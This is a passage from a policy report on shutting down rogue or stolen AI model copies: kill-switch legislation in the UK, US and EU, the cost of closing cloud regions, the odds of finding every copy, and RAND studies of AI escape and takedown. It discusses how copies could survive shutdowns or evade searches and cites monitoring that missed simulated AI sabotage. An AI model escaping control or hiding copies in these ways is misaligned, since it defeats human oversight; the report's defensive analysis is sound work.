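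The regulations would have had to deal with such practical problems in advance. Data centres used for AI would have needed the necessary equipment, a secure way for the minister to contact them and regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. Breaking these regulations would have been an offence. If the minister reasonably believed that someone was committing it or might be about to, the regulations could have let officials close the premises or turn the systems off themselves.

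The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown. If officials stepped in, the minister would also have had to explain the action to the operator in writing and tell it of its right to go to the High Court. The court could have cancelled the measure or ordered compensation, which the American bill does not mention. But the minister would have had to explain the action only to the operator or provider, so a hospital with servers in the building might have had to learn the reason from its cloud company.

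### What happened to the proposal

The Commons debated the bill on 16 June and sent it to the House of Lords without this power. MPs voted on three amendments that day, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). They voted 255 to 77 against one on reducing dependence on foreign technology.

In early September, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar shutdown power in the Lords. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that he called it "a necessary emergency kill switch" and argued that the government lacked a clear legal power to order an emergency shutdown. The government rejected the idea on 11 September. A spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access to models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere.

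This objection is reasonable against a national ban on a model but weaker against a power to stop machines. If a rogue copy is running in London, switching off its server stops that copy, whatever happens elsewhere. The objection would be stronger if the copy had already spread abroad, since Britain could then bear the cost of a shutdown without ending the threat.

An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot makes a more practical criticism in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*. Large organisations run thousands of connected models, agents and outside services, so shutting everything down to stop one agent could do more harm than the agent. He would prefer companies to know which credentials and network routes each agent can use, and to be able to revoke them individually. This is good advice for an organisation dealing with its own agents, but it helps less against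 a thief who rents a server in their own name, because the credentials belong to the thief and only the provider or a public authority can intervene.

He also argues that an emergency shutdown power would not have prevented the year's best-known incidents. That is probably true, but such a power is mainly meant to end incidents already under way.

The government later proposed its own changes. On 12 October, it announced that it would explore strengthening the bill against AI risks, and that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were considering how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). An amendment followed on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it aims to establish how AI security incidents happen and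 prevent them from recurring, and more detailed rules will follow after consultation.

Smith (2026) is more critical of the new clause in an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. On her reading, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. The bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. Smith expected the debate on 26 October to be Parliament's only real chance to examine the clause. Neither account mentions a power to shut down a data centre, and inspecting a developer would not stop a copy of its model that had already been stolen.

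### Directions on national security grounds

Under a separate power in Part 4 of the British bill, a minister could give directions to regulated organisations in the interests of national security. The bill regulates data centres, some digital services, large and medium-sized companies that manage other organisations' computer systems, and critical suppliers, so a cloud provider hosting a rogue copy could well be covered.

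A minister could argue that stopping a dangerous model is a matter of national security and direct the provider to stop it. This would avoid NC12's narrow definition of an AI system in use. But a direction to secure a network isn't obviously the same as an order to switch off a customer's machine, and Clement-Jones evidently thought the bill needed an explicit shutdown power. If a direction arrived during an attack, the provider would have to decide quickly whether it was lawful.

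Parliament might not see every direction. The government's default is to give it copies except where national security makes this impossible, according to a ministerial letter quoted in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Secrecy could help during a search, because a published order would warn whoever was running the stolen model. But secrecy would also make it harder for affected customers to find out why their service had stopped.

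Another proposed power would affect customers instead of hosts. In August, MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026) reported on plans to let the government order essential services to stop using technology from companies it considered a national security risk. If a hospital had unknowingly bought a chatbot that ran on stolen weights, such an order might make it stop using it. The stolen copy would remain on its server and could serve other customers.

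### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates developers of general-purpose models, whom it calls "providers". Article 55 requires developers of models that pose systemic risks to assess and reduce those risks, protect the models and their infrastructure against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents promptly. TechRadar emphasises that Article 55 contains no "red button". Article 93 allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

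A recall would have much the same limit as an order under the American bill, because the developer could take its model off the European market but could not retrieve a stolen copy. The cybersecurity duty is more relevant because it applies before a theft, when the developer can still prevent one. A cloud company that only rents out a server is not the provider of a model its customer installs there, so these duties would not apply to it.

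### Copies in other countries

A government can usually enforce an order only against people, companies or equipment within its reach. The table shows how far the two detailed proposals would extend if enacted as written.

| Where the copy runs | AI Kill Switch Act | NC12 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own machines in the US | Yes, if the developer is covered for that model | No |
| A server rented from an American provider in the US | Doubtful, unless the provider also sells that model | No |
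| The same provider's London region | Doubtful, for the same reason | Only if the copy is widely available or serves essential services, and poses a catastrophic risk |
| A foreign host with no business in either country | No | No |

In the London case, two governments could have influence over one machine. British officials could enter the building and cut the power. The American provider could stop the machine remotely through its control plane, so a US order to the company might take effect in London. If the copy were running in a British hospital's hijacked account, an American decision could interrupt British patients' care.

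This would affect a large part of the market. Onwurah told the Commons that Amazon and Microsoft account for 70% to 80% of the UK's public cloud, according to an estimate by the competition regulator. She also said that American law can compel US companies to hand over data held in Britain. American investigators could use that power to obtain records or disks from a London server, but an order to produce data doesn't require the company to shut the server down.

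Some British companies think the greater danger is that a foreign government will cut off services they rely on. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Mark Boost, the head of the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the proposed shutdown power but argued that dependence on foreign technology already gives other countries a kill switch over Britain's infrastructure. His company would benefit if customers left American providers, but the June order to Anthropic lends his concern some support because it shows that Washington was willing to withdraw foreigners' access to a commercial AI service.

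British ministers could control a British-owned data centre more easily, but a rogue copy could still run in another country. Britain also has limited influence over foreign developers because it depends on their models. Smith cites research which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. She blames regulation. Developers that object to new inspection powers might hold back more releases.

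When a copy runs outside a government's reach, that government has to ask local authorities for help. They would need their own legal power to stop the machine and enough evidence to justify using it. Britain's October proposals could make it harder to give some countries that evidence. Telecompaper reports that they would restrict international information sharing under the bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, whose other members are the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The restriction would reduce the risk of sensitive data reaching hostile governments, but if a stolen model turned up in Brazil or India, British regulators might need another legal route to send evidence to officials there.

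## What would it cost to shut down a cloud region or a whole provider?

If a provider knows which region a rogue copy is in but not which machine, it could switch off the whole region. No provider is known to have done this to remove a program, so any cost estimate has to be based on outages with other causes. Those outages suggest that closing Amazon's Northern Virginia region for three days would cost American companies between $2.5 billion and $33 billion, most plausibly $10 billion to $20 billion.

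### Northern Virginia, October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, a fault in one database service, DynamoDB, disrupted much of the Northern Virginia region. Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a name into the numerical address of a machine. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one copy of the software that updates these addresses was running unusually late and replaced a newer list with an old one. A second copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left DynamoDB with no addresses, and engineers had to repair the DNS entry by hand.

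They restored the addresses in just over two and a half hours, but the region took 14 and a half hours to recover. During the fault, the software that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its connections to many of them. Once DynamoDB was back, the software tried to reconnect to them all, and so many attempts timed out and rejoined the queue that it made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers slowed the flow of new requests and restarted the management machines selectively. Another backlog then left new machines without proper network connections for several hours.

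Customers' machines that were already running stayed on, although programs that needed DynamoDB failed. Parametrix, a company that monitors clouds and insures businesses against outages, found disruption at about 30% of the 7,000 online services it tracks. The outage affected Venmo's payments, Lyft's ride-matching and McDonald's ordering, among others. Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) estimates that US companies lost $500 million to $650 million, and reports that the damage was reduced because the worst phase came at night in the United States. Early guesses ranged from $75 million an hour to hundreds of billions of dollars, according to PC Gamer's *Estimates on the financial impact of yesterday's AWS outage*.

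Insurers expected to pay only a small part of this loss. CyberCube, which models cyber risks for insurers, estimated their losses at $38 million to $581 million, and Insurance Journal's *CyberCube* (2025) gives a likely figure of about $40 million, or 6% to 8% of Parametrix's total. The top of CyberCube's range is hard to reconcile with that total, because it would mean insurers covered nearly the whole loss. *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks* (Coyer and Alafriz, 2025) reports that most cyber policies exclude the first 8 to 12 hours of an outage and that contracts with providers offer customers little other relief.

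### A government data centre in South Korea, September 2025

On 26 September 2025, a fire broke out at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which runs computer systems for South Korea's ministries and local governments. Contractors were moving ageing lithium-ion batteries away from the servers as a precaution, according to Uptime Institute's *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder* (2025). The fire directly damaged 96 systems. Staff switched off another 551 to protect them after the cooling stopped, as Asia Business Daily's *Administrative System Recovery Rate at 7.3%* reports.

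The shutdown of those 551 systems is the closest available parallel to deliberately shutting down a region. The government planned to restart them in sequence and check each service, according to Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems (Comprehensive)*. Emergency reporting and post-office banking were among the first services to return.

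By 9 October, staff had restored 27.2% of the halted systems, or about 193 of 709, according to Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*. The government had by then raised the total from 647. Even if all 193 were among the 551 undamaged systems, roughly two-thirds of those 551 were still off after 13 days. w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025) reports that about 450 systems were working again by 23 October. Part of the delay came from the fire itself, since workers had to remove dust before restarting one of the computer rooms, which they wouldn't have to do after a clean shutdown.

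There appears to be no published estimate of the total loss. Some of it may be permanent, because one destroyed system, a shared drive, had no backup. It stored up to 30 GB of files for each official, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*.

### Drone strikes in the Gulf, March 2026

Iranian strikes damaged three AWS sites on 1 March 2026. Drones directly hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near the third damaged infrastructure in Bahrain, according to AWS's account in Bloomberg Government's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Two of the three availability zones in the UAE region failed at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* points out that this made the usual backup plan of relying on more than one zone fail.

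Firefighters at one site cut the power, including the generators, while they put out the fire. The strikes disrupted more than 109 AWS services, and customers spent days moving their work elsewhere, according to Cybersecurity News' *AWS Middle East (UAE) Region Hit by Drone Strikes, 109 Services Disrupted*. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that banking and payments were affected. *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* reports that services were still disrupted ten days later. Nobody seems to have published a loss estimate for this outage either.

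### Failures that reach every region

A software mistake can affect a whole provider. On 29 October 2025, Microsoft accidentally made a faulty configuration change to Azure Front Door, a network that directs visitors to customers' websites and programs (Actuarial Review, *Amazon AWS and Microsoft AFD Outages*). The failure was global and lasted several hours. Google Cloud also had a global outage on 12 June that year (Jain, 2026, *Critical cloud outage risk remains significant despite decline in occurrence*).

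A failure outside the cloud industry has a firmer loss estimate than either of them. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. PC Gamer cites a loss of $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500 (the 500 American companies with the highest revenue), at least eight times the estimated loss from the AWS outage. A deliberate shutdown would also stop running machines, and all of them. Many of the computers that crashed in 2024 needed repair by hand, but the comparison still suggests that stopping running machines costs much more than preventing new ones from starting.

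### What the loss models add

None of these outages closed a large commercial region completely for several days. To estimate such losses, insurers use models. *Cloud Down* (2018), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the risk-modelling firm AIR Worldwide, covers 12.4 million American businesses. For each one, the model multiplies daily turnover by the share of business that depends on the internet and by the gross profit margin. It then allows for backup plans and for a gradual return to normal. The results for the largest provider were:

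| Time offline | Total loss | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 day | $5.9 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 3 to 6 days | $14.7 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 5.5 to 11 days | $23.8 billion | $4.2 billion |

These figures are largely out of date because companies have moved much more of their work to the cloud since 2018, but the model's structure is still useful for seeing how losses build up.

Parametrix's *Cloud Outage and the Fortune 500* is newer and estimates losses for individual regions. If Northern Virginia's essential services failed completely, the Fortune 500 would lose $3.4 billion in 24 hours and $7.8 billion in 48. A 24-hour failure of all AWS regions in North America would cost them $11.4 billion. These figures leave out indirect losses, such as those of a shop whose payment company uses the failed region. Parametrix sells insurance against outages, so it has a commercial interest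 in high figures.

In July 2026, Parametrix and the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that assesses the cost of major cyber events, published estimates of what cloud outages would cost the UK. A 24-hour failure of AWS's Dublin region would cost directly affected companies about £1 billion in revenue, and a failure in Northern Virginia would cost £650 million (Salivio, 2026, *UK firms face major cloud outage risk, report says*). The loss from one event could reach £1.7 billion, according to Insurance Day's *UK cloud service outage event loss could reach £1.7bn* (2026).

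Only 11% of UK companies depend on the cloud for critical functions, but the share is 64% when weighted by revenue, according to Computer Weekly. Parametrix's announcement (2026) uses the weighted figure when it says that more than 60% of companies are dependent. Many of the largest firms therefore could not keep working through an outage, though most small firms could.

Regulators also want such models. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (Lopez and Nkameni, 2026) reports that the European insurance regulator has identified cloud outage as a key scenario for testing whether insurers could survive a cyber crisis.

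### Why twice the time need not mean twice the loss

In the Lloyd's model, an outage of 3 to 6 days lasts six times as long on average as one of half a day to a day, but costs only 2.5 times as much. Recovery time explains most of this gap. In the model, companies need one to seven days (2.7 on average) to return to normal once the cloud is back, however short the outage was. Losses decline steadily over that period, so recovery costs about as much as another 1.3 days offline. This more than doubles the cost of a short outage but raises the cost of a long one by a much smaller proportion.

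Backup plans, such as changing provider or going back to paper, also reduce the later losses. Lloyd's assumes that 80% of companies with turnovers above $1 billion get one working within a week, compared with 50% of smaller companies. On average, a plan cuts a company's losses by 40%.

Parametrix puts losses at $3.4 billion for the first day of an outage and another $4.4 billion for the second. A longer outage begins to affect manufacturers' inventory management, and then their supply chains. A short outage also only postpones some sales. A shopper who can't order a coat on Monday may order it on Tuesday, but after a week will probably have bought one elsewhere. Losses may therefore grow faster over the first few days, then more slowly as more companies find workarounds.

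### How a deliberate shutdown would differ

After a shutdown meant to remove a rogue copy, the machines have to stay off until somebody has checked their storage for the weights, because an ordinary restart could bring the copy back. This differs from an accidental outage, where engineers restart machines as soon as they have fixed the fault.

All the servers could read their own disks at the same time, so at 3 GB a second, each would get through 30 TB in under three hours. But many customers' disks are encrypted in a way that a provider such as AWS can't read. It would have to get those customers to check the disks themselves, and some would take days to answer. A region's customers would also need their machines back at roughly the same time, which could slow the restart. In October 2025, AWS needed three hours to reconnect to servers whose customer machines had kept running throughout.

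On the other hand, a provider can announce a deliberate shutdown. With a day's notice, customers could save their work and start their backups before the machines stop. In the Lloyd's model, only 65% of large companies and 40% of smaller ones have a backup plan working by the third day of an outage. Notice would let many companies avoid the losses of those first days, but it would also warn whoever was running the stolen copy.

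The provider could also close one zone at a time. In a region with three equal zones, customers who had spread their systems over all of them would keep about two-thirds of their capacity throughout. Customers in a single zone would have a shorter outage, because they would lose service only while that zone was off, but the search would take longer.

### Why other regions would fail too

According to CyberCube's *Stress Testing the Cloud*, Northern Virginia is AWS's oldest and largest region, and other regions depend on its management systems for signing in, routing and coordination. In October 2025, some customers couldn't sign in to AWS's management website even for regions outside Virginia. For an hour and a half, customers in every region who used standard AWS identities with Redshift, a data analysis service, couldn't run queries.

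This matters most to customers trying to move to a backup region, because they have to sign in before they can start machines there. Akamai, which sells competing services, points out that some companies' emergency instructions assumed access to AWS interfaces that had stopped working.

A deliberate shutdown could avoid much of this. In October, the management systems failed while customers' machines kept running. AWS could instead stop the customers' machines and leave the management systems on, so that people elsewhere could still sign in. It would need to rehearse this, because even a system that moves to another region as designed can fail. AWS's customer support system did so in October but still locked out legitimate customers, because another system was sending it invalid information.

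Customers' suppliers are harder to protect. A company with all its machines in Frankfurt may use a payroll or messaging service that runs in Virginia, and may not know that it runs there. Railway's engineers similarly didn't realise how much of their network depended on Google.

### A worked estimate

The estimates below cover losses to American companies if the Northern Virginia region closed for three days, if it closed for fourteen days, or if all of AWS in North America closed for three days. All three estimates rest on the following assumptions.

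- **Low:** A full shutdown costs no more per day than the October outage did. Parametrix's lower estimate, $500 million over 14.5 hours, gives $0.83 billion a day for all US companies.
- **Middle:** The Fortune 500 lose $3.4 billion on the first day and $4.4 billion on each later day, as in Parametrix's two-day scenario. Smaller companies' losses are left out.
- **High:** The middle figures apply, but smaller companies lose money too. In the Lloyd's model, the 1,000 largest companies bear 37% of the loss, so the high estimate divides the Fortune 500's losses by 0.37.
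- **Workarounds:** In the low and middle estimates, losses fall by 32% from the fourth day, because 80% of companies have found a workaround that saves 40%. The high estimate assumes no workarounds.
- **Whole provider:** Closing all of AWS in North America costs 3.35 times as much per day as closing Northern Virginia, the ratio between Parametrix's one-day figures ($11.4 billion and $3.4 billion).

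For Northern Virginia over three days, the middle estimate is 3.4 + 4.4 + 4.4 = $12.2 billion.

| Shutdown | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia, 3 days | $2.5 billion | $12 billion | $33 billion |
| Northern Virginia, 14 days | $9 billion | $45 billion | $164 billion |
| All of AWS in North America, 3 days | $8 billion | $41 billion | $111 billion |

The low figures are almost certainly too low for a full shutdown, because most machines kept running during the October failure and the worst hours came at night. The high figures may be too high, since Parametrix's model implies that a complete failure lasting 14.5 hours would cost the Fortune 500 alone about $2.1 billion, three to four times the company's later estimate of what the October failure cost all US businesses. Much of that gap is probably because the October failure was only partial, but the model has never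 been checked against a complete one.

None of the figures include losses during the recovery period. The Lloyd's model implies adding 1.3 days of losses for it, which would raise the middle estimate for a three-day shutdown of Northern Virginia from $12 billion to about $18 billion. A range of $10 billion to $20 billion therefore seems reasonable for that case. The fourteen-day estimates are much less reliable because they are extrapolated from a two-day scenario.

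Other countries would lose money too. A three-day shutdown in Virginia would cost British companies nearly £2 billion (about $2.5 billion), at £650 million a day. Shutting down a smaller region would cost less than shutting down Northern Virginia. Shutting down a specialist GPU provider would probably cost less too, because few shops or banks run their everyday systems there.

Insurers would bear only part of the loss. In the Lloyd's model, they cover 19% of losses from an outage of 3 to 6 days. At that share, they would pay $2.3 billion of the $12.2 billion. They might pay much less if their policies cover accidents and attacks but not a government-ordered shutdown.

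The American shutdown bill treats $100 million of damage by an AI system as grounds for an emergency order. On Parametrix's figures, a one-day outage of the Northern Virginia region would cost 34 times as much. Closing the region could be worth the cost only if a stolen copy threatened far more damage than the bill's minimum.

### Costs that the money figures miss

Lloyd's and Parametrix both count lost business, so their figures hardly include organisations that sell little or nothing. An ambulance service that can't see callers' locations, for example, loses no sales. A KPMG study for the British government covers some of these services and puts the cost of an attack on hospitals at £11.14 million, according to Cyber Exchange's *Government publishes independent study revealing cost of cyber attacks to UK economy*. That figure is an economic value for disrupted services and doesn't measure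 the harm to patients whose operations are delayed.

KPMG estimates that three days without online banking would cost between £5.5 million and £231 million, a range that shows how uncertain such figures are. The harm would also be uneven, because someone whose wages arrive three days late might miss a rent payment, while a customer with savings and a second bank might barely notice.

Shutting down a region could disable the tools of the people searching for the stolen copy. The October outage disabled the messaging service Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*, and for nearly three hours AWS's customers couldn't open or read support cases. An incident team's chat, its alarms and the logs it is studying might all run in the region it shuts down. The team would need to copy the logs elsewhere and agree on another way to communicate before switching off any machines.

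A deliberate shutdown could also make customers less willing to rely on a provider. ITPro's *US cloud 'kill switch' is as dangerous as ransomware, European businesses fear* reports on a survey of 1,500 British, French and German businesses. In it, 74% were at least somewhat worried that the US government might cut off their technology services, and more than half thought they couldn't last more than a day without the cloud. Proton, which ran the survey, sells European alternatives to American services, and companies may over- or underestimate how long they could last. Still, the answers suggest that many have no working substitute.

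### What backups and spare capacity would save

The Korean fire shows the difference between a copy of the data and a standby system that can take over. All but one of the 96 destroyed systems had backed-up data, but none had a standby server, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. Only 28 of the 647 systems in the initial count had one. As a result, the government expected to spend four weeks rebuilding the destroyed systems at a centre in Daegu, according to Asia Business Daily's *96 Systems Completely Destroyed*.

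In a regional shutdown, a standby system helps only if it is in another region. Many large companies lacked one in 2023. More Fortune 500 companies used Northern Virginia than any other region, and more than a third relied on it alone, according to Carrier Management (2023). If the companies that account for half the loss in the middle estimate had standby systems elsewhere that prevented 90% of their losses, a three-day shutdown of Northern Virginia would cost $6.7 billion instead of $12.2 billion.

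They would save this much only if the other regions had enough spare machines. If a provider has four equal regions and one closes, each of the remaining three has to take on a third more work, so every region must normally keep a quarter of its machines free. That is expensive during a shortage, when a provider can sell every machine it has. Customers who had reserved standby machines would get them. The rest would compete for whatever was left, unless the provider gave hospitals and payment systems priority.

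Standby machines in another AWS region would be useless if all of AWS shut down. Customers would need a second provider, and to run their programs there they would have to change any that rely on a service only AWS offers, such as DynamoDB. A hospital that wants to keep working through such a shutdown has to maintain a second version of its most important systems with that provider, test it regularly and pay for both versions.

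## Would shutting down a region or provider remove the copy?

Shutting down a region would stop every copy of a stolen model running there, but it would eliminate the model only if no usable weights file survived there or anywhere else. Nobody has tried this against a stolen frontier model, so the evidence consists of simple calculations, expert analysis, a policy exercise and fiction written to explore the problem.

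### What survives when the power goes off

Like taking down a single account, cutting a region's power stops inference but leaves the weights in storage, so a provider that restarts the region without searching it has only paused the copy. The weights may also already be in a second region, because many customers use storage that automatically duplicates their data there, including any stolen files. The shutdown could even start a copy in another region, because standby software launches machines there when the first region stops responding. If an intruder had hidden the model in a system protected this way, the model could be running again within minutes.

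Customers who leave in a hurry may also take the model with them. After the drone strikes in the Gulf, AWS's customers spent days moving their work elsewhere. A hospital with a hijacked account would move its disk images too, including any that held the weights. A provider could let customers move databases and ordinary servers immediately, but hold back GPU servers and unusually large files until it had checked them. That would catch a careless thief, but not one who had split the weights into small encrypted files.

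Closing every region of one provider would affect only the copies at that company. The 1.05 TB file assumed earlier also fits on a portable disk, and a human thief has probably kept a copy on one, beyond the reach of any cloud shutdown. To run the model from that disk, the thief would need another eight data-centre GPUs. Defenders can therefore realistically aim to stop every running copy and make new hardware hard to get, even if they can never prove that the last file is gone.

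### The chance of finding every copy

Suppose 20 copies are running, each in a separate account, and defenders plan to stop them all at once. If defenders have a 95% chance of finding each copy beforehand, independent of the others, their chance of finding all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

| Chance of finding each copy | Chance of finding all 20 | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 2 |
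| 95% | 36% | 1 |
| 99% | 82% | 0.2 |
| 99.7% | 94% | 0.06 |

Closing a region stops only the copies inside it. If 15 of the 20 were in Northern Virginia, a shutdown would stop those 15 whether or not anyone had found them. Defenders would still have to find the other five. With a 95% chance of finding each one, they would find all five 77% of the time, compared with 36% for all 20. This improvement depends on most of the copies being in one region.

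The calculation assumes that each search succeeds or fails independently, which is unlikely to be true. Copies may share a payment card, a machine image or an unaltered weights file, so finding one could lead to the rest. In the extreme case, where a single clue exposes either all the copies or none, defenders have a 95% chance of finding all 20, instead of 36%, and a 5% chance of finding none.

Differences between the copies lower the chance of finding them all. Suppose 19 copies run at providers that are certain to find them, and one runs at a host that ignores every request. The average chance of discovery is still 95%, but the chance of finding all 20 is zero. Taking the copies down at slightly different times also lowers the chance of removing them all, because whoever runs them can move the rest when the first one stops.

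Searching again with the same tool doesn't help much either. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks by an AI system. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time, so an average run caught at least 23% of them. If the runs had been independent, ten at that rate would have missed only about three attacks. The test concerned sabotage by a developer's own model, not stolen weights, but a search for copies could easily have the same weakness.

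Defenders also won't know that there are 20 copies. They could estimate the number by running two searches that use different evidence, a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose a search of payment records finds 15 copies, a search by file hashes finds 12, and nine appear in both. The payment search has then found three-quarters of the copies that the hash search found. If it also found three-quarters of all the copies, there are 20. The two searches together have found 18, so about two are still missing. The estimate will be too low if some copies are hard to find by either method, such as a compressed model in an account opened with a false identity.

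### If the copies keep spreading

A single takedown may not be enough if the copies are making new ones. The outcome then depends on how fast they multiply and how fast defenders remove them. If *g* is the daily rate of copying and *r* the daily rate of removal, an initial number *N* becomes

*N* × e^((*g* − *r*)*t*)

after *t* days. With copying at 10% a day and removal at 20%, the number halves about every week (ln 2 ÷ 0.1 = 6.9 days), and 20 copies fall to about one in a month. With the rates swapped, the number doubles every week and 20 copies become about 400 in a month.

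A regional shutdown reduces the number of copies once but may not change the rates of copying and removal. If it removed 90% of the copies while copying still outpaced removal by ten percentage points a day, the number would recover in 23 days. At the earlier middle estimate of $12 billion for three days without Northern Virginia, each day gained would cost over $500 million. The shutdown could still be worth the cost if defenders used the time to raise the removal rate, for example by getting hashes to every provider.

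Nobody has measured how fast a stolen frontier model would spread or how fast its copies would be removed, but earlier evidence allows rough estimates. The Toronto worm reached about 20 machines in a week, a continuous growth rate of about 43% a day if it began on one. Those machines had planted weaknesses and no defenders, and most of them held no weights. Mandiant's median dwell time of 14 days corresponds to a continuous removal rate of 5% a day, if investigators remove intruders as soon as they find them. The 122-day median for espionage corresponds to 0.6%. A search that begins with a theft date and hashes should be faster.

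Neither the copying rate nor the removal rate would stay constant. Copying would slow as free eight-GPU servers ran out. Removal would probably slow too, because defenders would find the easy-to-spot copies first and be left with the well-hidden ones.

When only a few copies remain, chance also affects whether defenders can remove them all. If one copy survives a takedown and copying then runs at twice the rate of removal, defenders still have a 50% chance of removing it and every copy descended from it. With five survivors, the chance is only 3%. Reducing the number of survivors from five to one therefore helps a lot, even when defenders can't be sure of reaching zero.

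### What RAND found about larger shutdowns

If copies were running in many countries, a government might consider measures much larger than closing a provider. Vermeer (2025) examines three in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, an American policy research organisation. He chose options that could have worldwide reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. They are meant for an AI that is spreading around the world and about to cause a catastrophe, a far more extreme case than a criminal renting servers for a stolen model.

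*Electromagnetic pulse.* A nuclear weapon detonated in space produces a pulse that induces high voltages in wires. At its peak, the pulse could induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components. But buildings weaken it. Windowless metal siding reduces the field tenfold, and Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. Each detonation covers only about 100,000 square kilometres at high strength, so it would take 50 to 100 to cover the contiguous United States, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. The pulse might wreck the power grid, which people would need to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers could mistake the attack for a first strike. He suggests that cutting power to the data centres would probably be better if authorities know which ones to target.

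*Shutting down the internet.* Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to share which addresses they can reach. If all the largest network companies withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable, but many of them are outside the United States. The DNS, which translates names into numerical addresses, looks easier to disable because American organisations run nine of its 12 sets of root servers. But stored copies of the records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would mean cutting off more than 1,000 exchange points and some 600 undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links.

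Even a successful internet shutdown would contain the AI without removing it, because a copy in a data centre would keep running as long as it had power. Providers might lose remote access to their own control planes, and Vermeer points out that people would have to coordinate the removal without the internet.

Vermeer considers AI tools more promising than the other two options, but highly speculative. One such tool would be "digital vermin", programs that spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. In a shared cloud, they would also take computing power from paying customers. The other would be a "hunter/killer" AI that tracks down copies and deletes them. It could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But it would need enough independence to defeat a capable opponent, and people might then lose control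 of it as well.

He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread worldwide, and that governments should focus on prevention and on planning with other countries in advance. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, so his paper doesn't show whether closing a region would work. It does suggest that if a regional shutdown missed a copy, a government would have no dependable global measure to use next.

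### What officials wanted in a simulated crisis

RAND has also studied how officials might respond to such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise, held over two months from spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the president on a response. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four groups, and analysts filled the rest.

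The exercise began with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories.

In the first half, participants in every group debated who was behind the attack because their response depended on the answer. They wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if it was China, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI. The same uncertainty could delay the takedown of a stolen model, since a provider may find the copy long before anyone knows whether a foreign state, a criminal or the model itself put it there.

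Participants also looked for "no-regret" options, meaning steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. The term seems too generous for isolating a large commercial data centre, given what an outage costs. Participants did recognise the wider problem, and asked for estimates of the social and economic effects of emergency measures.

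In all four runs, participants doubted that the United States could shut down robots, vehicles and infrastructure controls on a wide scale. They wanted to know which systems were most at risk and how to switch off only those, which they thought would require arrangements with the companies that make and run them. Their ideas for attacking the AI ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In the two runs that discussed the public's role, some participants wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

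Many participants in RAND's exercise thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread as far as they had in the second half. RAND had written that situation to be very bad, and the participants' judgement was not based on a test of any shutdown method. The exercise is better evidence that officials would lack a quick way to analyse an unfamiliar AI system, secure communications, backups for essential services and a plan written before the crisis. Some participants also wanted to capture a version of the model for study, which a provider could prevent by wiping disks too soon.

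### What escape stories assume

Several writers have used fiction to think through an escape. Each story contains assumptions about shutdown that readers can check, but none is evidence of what would happen.

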